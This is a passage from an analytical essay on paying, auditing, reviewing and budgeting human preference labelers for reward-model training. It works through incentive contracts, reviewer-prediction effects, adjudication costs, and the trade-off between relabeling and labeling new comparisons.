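where $c$ is 0 if careful labelers match no more often than chance and 1 if they always match.

If a fully careful labeler matches the expert 73% of the time, as OpenAI's researchers matched one another, $c$ is 0.46. Raising $\eta$ from 80% to 95% then raises the expected match rate only from 68.4% to 71.9%. Suppose the labeler would want $30 for the extra effort. Pay would have to rise by almost $9 for each point of agreement. But with 100 checks, luck alone can move the match rate by about nine points either way, or about $78. A labeler who dislikes uncertain income will want more money in return for that risk. (If labelers cared only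 about their average pay, the right contract would work perfectly with any number of checks.)

Liu and colleagues compare a bonus contract, which adds a fixed sum if enough checks match, with a linear contract, which pays a little more for every match. They calculate how far the company falls short of what it would gain if it could see $\eta$ directly. As the number of checks $n$ grows, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

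$$\text{bonus: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}} \qquad\quad \text{linear: } \frac{1}{I\,n} \qquad\quad \text{where } I = \frac{c^2}{1-c^2\eta^2}$$

Here $I$ measures how much one check reveals about the labeler's care, with $\eta$ at the level best for the company. Going from 100 to 400 checks cuts the shortfall by about 75% under the linear contract and 56% under the bonus contract. The paper also proves that no contract can make the shortfall shrink at a faster rate than the linear one. A bonus motivates labelers mainly when they are near the cutoff, since those who are almost sure to pass or fail gain little from extra care.

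They recommend repeated comparisons over expert checks, reasoning that a careful person should rarely contradict an earlier answer. Their main simulation assumes that fully careful labelers give the same answer 99% of the time. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, however, people gave the same answer only 68% of the time. The table shows how much this rate matters, assuming that the best $\eta$ is 0.9.

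| Type of check | Careful labeler matches | $I$ | Checks needed for the same linear result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 73% | 0.26 | 100 |
| Repeat, as simulated | 99% | 4.3 | 6 |
| Repeat, at the measured rate | 68% | 0.14 | 176 |

The last row is a rough estimate because it is based on 75 judgments and assumes those participants were always careful. Still, repeated comparisons may be much less informative than the simulation suggests, at least for personal preferences.

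Real labelers also have better ways to cheat than flipping a coin. A labeler who always picks the longer response will match their own earlier answers every time, and so earn full pay without reading anything. If an expert does the checks, a labeler can try to guess what the expert will choose, which labelers in the model don't do.

### Removing labelers

Threatening to dismiss labelers who fail an audit is like a bonus contract with higher stakes. Zhang and colleagues relied mainly on extra guidance while collecting Community Alignment, a dataset with 3,603 labelers in five countries, but they also removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed checks.

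New labelers first completed ten training tasks, including attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. Anyone who failed two tests was removed. Labelers worked in groups of 500, and a group could start the main work only if it passed at least 85% of its attention tests and auditors rated at least 85% of its written explanations as medium or high quality. In the main phase, labelers explained 28% of their choices. The team removed people who kept writing poor explanations, copied text or seemed to be using AI.

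None of these checks required labelers to share an auditor's taste, and labelers were instructed to ignore "what you think the company or others might value". Dismissing labelers for failing these checks is therefore easier to defend than dismissing them for low agreement with a reviewer.

A fixed limit on failures can still be unfair to labelers who do more work. The median labeler made 67 comparisons, which would mean about 19 explanations if 28% of comparisons had one. Suppose auditors read every explanation and wrongly rate 5% of good ones as poor. A labeler who wrote 19 good explanations would have a 25% chance of getting at least two poor ratings, and one who wrote 60 would have an 81% chance. The real risk was lower because auditors read only a sample, but a limit based on the share of poor explanations would treat the two labelers more equally.

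### Learning to predict the reviewer

Labelers can pass audits by learning their reviewer's habits. If several corrections favor shorter answers, a labeler may start choosing the shorter one whenever a comparison looks close. The agreement rate then goes up, and both the labeler and the reviewer may believe that the labeler has improved.

Suppose a labeler and a reviewer are each right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. The labeler then learns to predict the reviewer's answer with 90% accuracy, whether or not the reviewer is right. The table shows the results for 100 comparisons.

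| | Labeler judges independently | Labeler predicts the reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only the reviewer right | 16 | 8 |
| Only the labeler right | 16 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 18 |
| **They agree** | **68** | **90** |
| **Labeler right** | **80** | **74** |

When the labeler stops judging independently and learns to predict the reviewer, agreement rises from 68% to 90%, while the labeler's accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. The accuracy of the answers they agree on falls further, from 94% (64 of 68) to 80% (72 of 90), which is no better than the reviewer's answer alone. The labeler now catches only two of the reviewer's 20 mistakes, down from 16.

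An audit usually shows labelers one person's quick decisions, including that person's mistakes and quirks. People who favor senior review might argue that labelers should learn to predict the researchers, because the researchers' judgment is the standard. This is reasonable if labelers are learning what a researcher would choose after a careful look. On projects that hire people for their own opinions, labelers who predict the reviewer aren't giving the opinions they were hired for.

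A second reviewer who has never corrected the labeler can help show whether feedback has improved the labeling. If agreement with the usual reviewer rises from 68% to 90% but agreement with the second reviewer hardly changes, the labeler has probably learned the usual reviewer's habits rather than the task. Changing reviewers regularly also gives labelers less reason to learn any one reviewer's habits.

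### Explanations and appeals

When reviewers explain their corrections, it is easier to tell a rule from a reviewer's taste. A team could require reviewers to cite a guideline or a checkable fact for every correction, and to record anything else as a disagreement that doesn't count against the labeler. A team that pays labelers based on agreement should leave these disagreements out of the pay calculation.

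Labelers also need a way to appeal, because reviewers' corrections are sometimes wrong. In the example, while the labeler still judges independently, the labeler and reviewer disagree on 32 comparisons, and the labeler is right on half of them. If the reviewer corrects all 32, the labeler learns something false from 16 of the corrections.

Suppose the labeler appeals every correction, and a second reviewer, also right 80% of the time, judges each comparison without seeing either answer. The second reviewer would overturn about 13 of the 16 wrong corrections and about three of the 16 right ones, leaving about six wrong outcomes instead of 16. In practice, labelers would probably appeal less often, especially if they are paid per comparison or worry about seeming difficult. Paying them for time spent on appeals and keeping appeals out of performance scores would help.

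Teams can also test whether their feedback works. In *Crowd Guilds*, a two-week experiment with 300 Mechanical Turk workers, peers assessed the work of both groups, but only one group saw the assessments. A preference team could likewise audit everyone and send corrections to a random half. A reviewer who had sent none of the corrections, and didn't know who had received them, would then need to judge new work from both halves.

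## What a review layer costs compared with another label

A review layer can work and still be a poor use of money, because the same money could buy more labels. A team can compare the two options by expressing every cost in labels. If a reviewer earns twice as much per hour as a labeler and takes 50% longer on each comparison, one review costs as much as three labels.

### Three ways to fix 200 errors

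Suppose a team has 1,000 comparisons with one label each. Labelers are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, so 200 labels are wrong. A review costs three labels. The team could

- have a reviewer check every label with the first answer visible, catching half of the errors
- buy a second label for every comparison and send the 320 disputes to an adjudicator who is right 90% of the time
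- buy a second label for every comparison and a third ordinary label for each dispute.

| | Extra cost in labels | Errors fixed | Errors left | Cost per error fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependent review of everything | 3,000 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Second label, adjudicator on disputes | 1,960 | 128 | 72 | about 15 |
| Second label, third label on disputes | 1,320 | 96 | 104 | about 14 |

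In the second and third rows, 40 errors remain because both labelers made them, so no dispute arose. The adjudicator gets 32 of the disputes wrong, and a third labeler gets 64 wrong.

Dependent review is expensive because the reviewer spends most of their time on the 800 labels that were already right. A second label costs a third as much as a review, and disagreements between the two labels show which comparisons need a closer look. The US medical coders similarly cut their quality-control effort by 75%, partly by calling in a third person only for disputes.

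The averages slightly understate how many labels adjudication takes per error fixed. Using an adjudicator instead of a third labeler takes another 640 labels and fixes 32 more errors, or 20 labels per additional error fixed. That is still fewer than the 30 for dependent review.

Auditing a sample is also expensive by this measure. Checking 100 labels costs as much as 300 labels and fixes ten errors, which is again 30 labels per error. But an audit also measures quality, and it may prevent errors. Lyberg argues that quality control has a healthy psychological effect on everyone involved, but doesn't measure the effect. If a 5% audit costing 150 labels made labelers careful enough to get 82% of labels right, it would prevent 20 errors at under eight labels each, less than any option in the table.

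### What changes the order

The next table shows the cost per error fixed when one assumption changes at a time. In the last two rows, all labelers get the same subset of comparisons wrong, and their errors on the rest are independent.

| What changes | Dependent review | Adjudicator on disputes | Third label on disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 30 | 15 | 14 |
| A review costs two labels | 20 | 13 | 14 |
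| A review costs one label | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Labelers are right 60% of the time | 15 | 13 | 31 |
| Labelers are right 70% of the time | 20 | 13 | 17 |
| Labelers are right 90% of the time | 60 | 21 | 16 |
| All labelers share half of their errors | 30 | 22 | 17 |
| All labelers share three quarters of their errors | 30 | 34 | 26 |

A review layer is most likely to be worth choosing over another label when reviews are cheap. In the 1965 Swedish census, checking codes cost a little over 20% as much as the original coding, according to Lyberg. Some of the records were only sample-checked, so the cost per checked record was higher, but a quick check by someone who could see the original code may well have cost less than coding the record again. A preference reviewer still has to read both responses, so a review is unlikely to cost much less than a label unless the reviewer checks only one thing,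 such as whether a quotation exists. AI reviewers could cost far less, but they share errors of their own.

When labelers are less than about 76% accurate, an adjudicator is a more cost-effective way to settle disputes than a third label, which is nearly as unreliable as the first two. This assumes that adjudicators stay 90% accurate when labelers do badly, which is plausible if the labelers are new but much less so if the comparisons are hard for everyone. Dependent reviewers also do worse on hard material. In the Swedish study, they removed only 34% of the errors on difficult industry codes, and at that rate their cost in the first row would rise from 30 to 44.

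The last two rows understate the effect of shared errors. When labelers share half of their errors, the two methods that rely on disputes fix only about 70 of the 200, and when they share three quarters, only about 40. A reviewer who understands the task better could still fix 100, so a team that needs fewer than 10% errors has to review labels that nobody disputes.

Fixing the instructions is sometimes cheaper than adding a review layer or another label. In one study of the Swedish Labor Force Survey, the coder was solely responsible for only about 24% of the errors in industry codes. Most of the others came from the coding scheme or the aids that coders used. After the 1970 census, Statistics Sweden merged some occupations that coders had trouble telling apart, such as chemists and physicists, and the error rate for occupation fell from 13.5% to almost 8% in 1975. Coders also had fewer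 variables to handle that year, so the merger doesn't explain the whole drop. A preference team can make similar fixes by allowing ties or adding a missing rule, and a new rule keeps preventing errors in later batches at no further cost.

### Buying new comparisons instead

The team could also leave the 200 errors alone and label more comparisons. To see what this is worth, count a right label as one step in the right direction and a wrong label as one step back. If $n$ labels are each right with probability $q$, the expected progress is $n(2q-1)$, while the random scatter grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. So the labels carry roughly as much information as

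$$n(2q-1)^2$$

error-free ones. At 80% accuracy, 1,000 labels are worth about 360. The table compares each way of correcting them with spending the same money on new comparisons. The last column shows how much it would have to cost to prepare a new comparison, before anyone labels it, for correction to be the better choice.

| | Value after correction | Value with new comparisons instead | Break-even preparation cost, in labels |
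| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third label on disputes | 627 | 835 | 0.8 |
| Adjudicator on disputes | 733 | 1,066 | 0.9 |
| Dependent review of everything | 640 | 1,440 | 2.9 |

If prompts are free and a model writes the responses, labeling new comparisons is always better than putting more work into existing ones. If people must write the prompts, or the project needs questions from specialists, preparing a new comparison could easily cost more than labeling it once. Then it makes sense to put more work into the comparisons the team already has.

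This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the new comparisons are as informative as the old ones and that training averages out random errors.

The assumptions are safest for testing models. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that a team with a large enough budget should label each item once to find the better of two classifiers. A reward model is a classifier because it predicts which of two responses people prefer. Part of the proof uses the same quantity, $2q-1$. Taking the majority of three labels per item multiplies it by $1 + 2q(1-q)$, which is never more than 1.5, while labeling three times as many items has the same effect as multiplying it by $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73.

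Suppose one reward model is right 80% of the time and another 75%, with independent errors, and the labels are 80% accurate. With single labels on 1,500 items, the better model would score higher about 97% of the time. If the same 1,500 labels were instead used to take a majority of three on each of 500 items, it would score higher about 93% of the time. Dorner and Hardt proved the advantage of single labels only for large label budgets, but they also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer, and one label per item was consistently best.

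They list three exceptions where repeated labels can be better: when unlabeled items are expensive, when label errors favor the worse model, or when voting improves the labels mainly where that helps the better model. The second is a real danger in preference labeling. If labelers prefer long answers and the worse reward model scores long answers higher, single labels will overstate its accuracy, and buying more of them won't help. The result also applies only to deciding which model is better. With 80% accurate labels, a reward model that is right 80% of the time would appear to be right only 68% of the time, so a team that wants to publish the accuracy needs cleaner labels or a correction.

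A test can be cheaper still, because labels matter only where the two models disagree. In the example, they disagree on 35% of items, so 975 of the 1,500 labels don't affect the ranking. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) reports that labeling only the items on which candidates disagreed settled the choice in all 108 conditions it examined. Labeling 20% of the items was not enough to be certain of the choice in 96 of the conditions, and labeling 30% was not enough in 11.

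### Repeated labels in training

The evidence on training is more mixed. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) added random errors to the labels of 12 datasets with known answers, then trained decision trees on the noisy labels. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, when labels were 60% accurate, relabeling the same 100 examples improved the model more than labeling new ones. When labels were 80% accurate and there were only 50 examples to start from, labeling new examples was better. More generally, relabeling helped when labels were poor and the model had already learned most of what extra examples could teach it.

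By the rough guide, new examples would have been the better choice in both cases. Even if relabeling had removed every error from the 100 mushroom examples, they would have been worth 100 error-free labels, while 5,000 new labels at 60% accuracy would have been worth 200. Decision trees probably do worse than the guide predicts because they can fit individual wrong labels instead of averaging them out.

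Sheng and colleagues also varied the cost of preparing an example. If preparing one costs $C_U$ and each label costs $C_L$, then $T$ examples with $N$ labels in total cost

$$C_U T + C_L N$$

When preparing an example cost as much as three labels, an example with five labels cost as much as eight labels, and an example with one label cost as much as four. The same budget therefore bought half as many examples when each had five labels. At 60% label accuracy, using five labels per example beat using one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

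Choosing which examples to relabel helped further. Sheng and colleagues found that giving extra labels to the examples with the most evenly split votes eventually did worse than giving every example the same number. When labelers are 60% accurate, the majority is almost certainly right on an example with 600 votes to 400, but the votes still look split, so the method keeps adding labels. An example with three matching votes looks settled, even though there is a 23% chance that all three are wrong. A better method combined the probability that the current majority was wrong with the uncertainty of the model's prediction. It raised average accuracy to 79.5%, from 73.7% with equal numbers of labels.

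A preference team should copy the combined method with some care, because it gives low priority to any comparison on which the model is confident, including easy comparisons with a wrong label.

All of these errors were simulated and independent, and decision trees differ greatly from language models. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) is closer to reward modeling. With its budget of 12,000 annotations, a team could label 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times. Dorner and Hardt summarize its finding as the opposite of the decision-tree result: for fine-tuning modern language models with realistic label errors, more examples beat more labels per example. One possible reason, cited in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, is that large pretrained models often lean toward correct answers even when trained on poor labels.

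Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, also favor single labels, and they show how to estimate a labeler's accuracy without any repetition. Where Dawid and Skene's method needs other people's labels, Khetan and colleagues use the trained model as the second opinion:

1. Train a model on the raw labels.
2. Compare each labeler's answers with the model's predictions and estimate how often the labeler is wrong.
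3. Train again, giving less weight to labels from people who seem unreliable. If two answers are equally common, a labeler with an estimated accuracy of 70% in effect supplies a soft label of 0.7.
4. Repeat with the new model.

This works if each labeler judges enough items and if labelers are accurate enough overall for the first model to learn something. It also assumes new items cost almost nothing. The experiments used only images, some with simulated workers and some with real crowd labels. Like Dawid and Skene's method, this one can't detect a mistake that most labelers share.

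How much a model still has to learn also mattered in other image research. In *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), performance on one dataset soon stopped rising with more images, so spending part of the budget on repeated labels reduced it very little. On noisier data with low agreement, performance kept improving as more images were labeled. Repeated labels were worth their cost only with training methods that used each person's labels separately.

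A team that doesn't know which case it is in can start with single labels and decide later. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a rule under which every item gets one label, then each further label goes to the item with the least certain answer until the money runs out.

### OpenAI's choice

OpenAI's summarization team knew that a majority of three labelers would agree with the researchers more often than a single labeler did. It still bought one label for most comparisons, "to maximize label throughput". It never trained reward models on both kinds of labels to compare them, so the choice was a judgment about costs.

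The choice between new comparisons and third labels probably mattered less than it seems. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that, between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, doubling the number raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%. In the rough guide, spending the money on new comparisons gave the team as much information as 835 error-free labels, compared with 627 for third labels. That difference is about 0.4 of a doubling, which at that rate would raise accuracy by less than half a percent. With a gain this small, a modest preparation cost or a few shared errors could make either option the better one.

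The guide also helps explain why leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve the reward model. Suppose four fifths of the labels are 80% accurate and the rest are 65% accurate. For every 1,000 labels collected, the full set is equivalent to about 292 error-free labels, and the set without the weaker group is equivalent to 288. When training gives all labels equal weight, a small group of weak labelers is worth keeping if its accuracy is more than half as far above 50% as everyone else's. Here everyone else is 30 points above 50%, so the break-even point is 15 points above, or 65%. Labelers who had passed OpenAI's screening were probably more accurate than that.

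Low-confidence labels were worth keeping too. OpenAI worked out a confidence cutoff for each labeler, above which their labels should agree with the researchers' 80% of the time, but ended up using it only to choose the comparisons for testing reward models.

These results are evidence against paying reviewers to find labels to delete. They are weaker evidence on paying reviewers to correct labels, since a corrected label stays in the data. They also wouldn't apply to labelers who guess, or to a group that shares a wrong idea of the task, as OpenAI's labelers seem to have in 2019.

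### Putting the best people first

Most teams promote their best labelers to reviewer. Lyberg argues that this may be backwards. Suppose half of the coders make errors 20% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and that reviewers from either group catch half of the errors they see. If the better group reviews the weaker group's work, the final error rate is

$$20\% \times 0.5 = 10\%$$

If the better group codes and the weaker group reviews, it is

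$$10\% \times 0.5 = 5\%$$

Planners suggested this arrangement for both the 1965 and the 1970 Swedish censuses, but Lyberg reports a "psychological resistance among management".

The advice holds even if better coders are also better reviewers. If the weaker group caught only 30% of errors in review, the final error rate would be 7%, and the better group would have to catch more than 65% as reviewers to beat that. Even if the weaker group caught nothing, the rate would be 10%, the same as under the usual arrangement.

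Wrong corrections are a bigger threat. If the weaker reviewers also changed 5% of the correct labels, the final error rate would rise from 5% to 9.5%. Dependent reviewers of medical codes almost never changed correct codes, but a weak labeler might easily change a correct label if free to overrule a strong labeler on a close preference.

The calculation also holds only if the team has as many good labelers as weak ones. In the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons, having the reviewers do all the labeling would take 3,000 labels and leave 100 errors, while ordinary labeling followed by dependent review would take 4,000 and leave the same number. A team with 20 labelers and two reviewers can't have the reviewers label everything, but it can at least send the comparisons it expects to be hard straight to them, instead of having them recheck the easy ones.

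When a strong judge has already labeled a comparison, weaker votes add little. Sheng and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote among three labelers. If the labelers are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, their majority is right 90.2% of the time, barely better than the best labeler alone.

### Pay, delay and scarce reviewers

Published prices are rare, and they vary with the task. For ReportLogic, the benchmark of long research reports, Zhao and colleagues paid annotators about $28 per annotated instance. All 25 annotators had at least a master's degree, and for each instance they compared two long reports on eight qualities. If each of the three annotators on an instance earned that amount, 1,000 instances would cost $84,000, compared with $28,000 for one annotation each. Adjudication by a researcher with a PhD was an additional cost, which Zhao and colleagues don't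 report.

Wen and colleagues report that CHEEMS labelers each completed about 40 three-way comparisons per day, but they don't report pay. At that rate, ranking 1,000 sets once takes 25 person-days, and having two people rank every set takes 50. The two 30% checks would add 15 more if they went at the same speed, for a total of 65 before any discussions, escalations or final validation by researchers. The 40 person-days beyond the first ranking could instead have produced single rankings of another 1,600 sets. Since a ranking of three responses yields up to three pairs, the labelers spent an average of at least four minutes on each pair.

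Collecting OpenAI's summarization data took thousands of labeler hours and significant researcher time. Because of the expense, the team couldn't collect an equally large set of good human-written summaries, which would have shown whether comparisons were the best use of the money.

Counting costs in labels also leaves out how much harder it is to hire another expert than another labeler. Wen and colleagues had few experienced reviewers, so they let them see the first label to help them cover as many labels as possible. Lyberg goes further and says that complex coding has no true experts, meaning people who are always right.

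Suppose 20 labelers each judge 40 comparisons a day, and a reviewer, who takes 50% longer on each, gets through about 27. Reviewing all 800 judgments would take 30 reviewers. If two labelers judge each comparison, the team finishes 400 comparisons a day and has 128 disputes, which would take five reviewers to resolve. With only two reviewers, the queue would grow by about 75 disputes a day and reach more than 2,200 after six weeks. By then the assistant would probably have changed, and many of the rulings would concern responses it no longer writes.

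The team can reduce its reviewers' work by collecting two more ordinary labels on each disputed comparison and asking for a ruling only if those also split. If errors are independent, this costs 1,947 labels per 1,000 comparisons and fixes 137 errors. That is slightly cheaper than sending every dispute to an adjudicator, and it fixes nine more errors with about a third as many rulings. The team would finish only about 300 comparisons a day because some need four labels, but two reviewers could easily handle the 31 daily rulings. The extra round delays the disputed comparisons, though the other 68% could go into training immediately.
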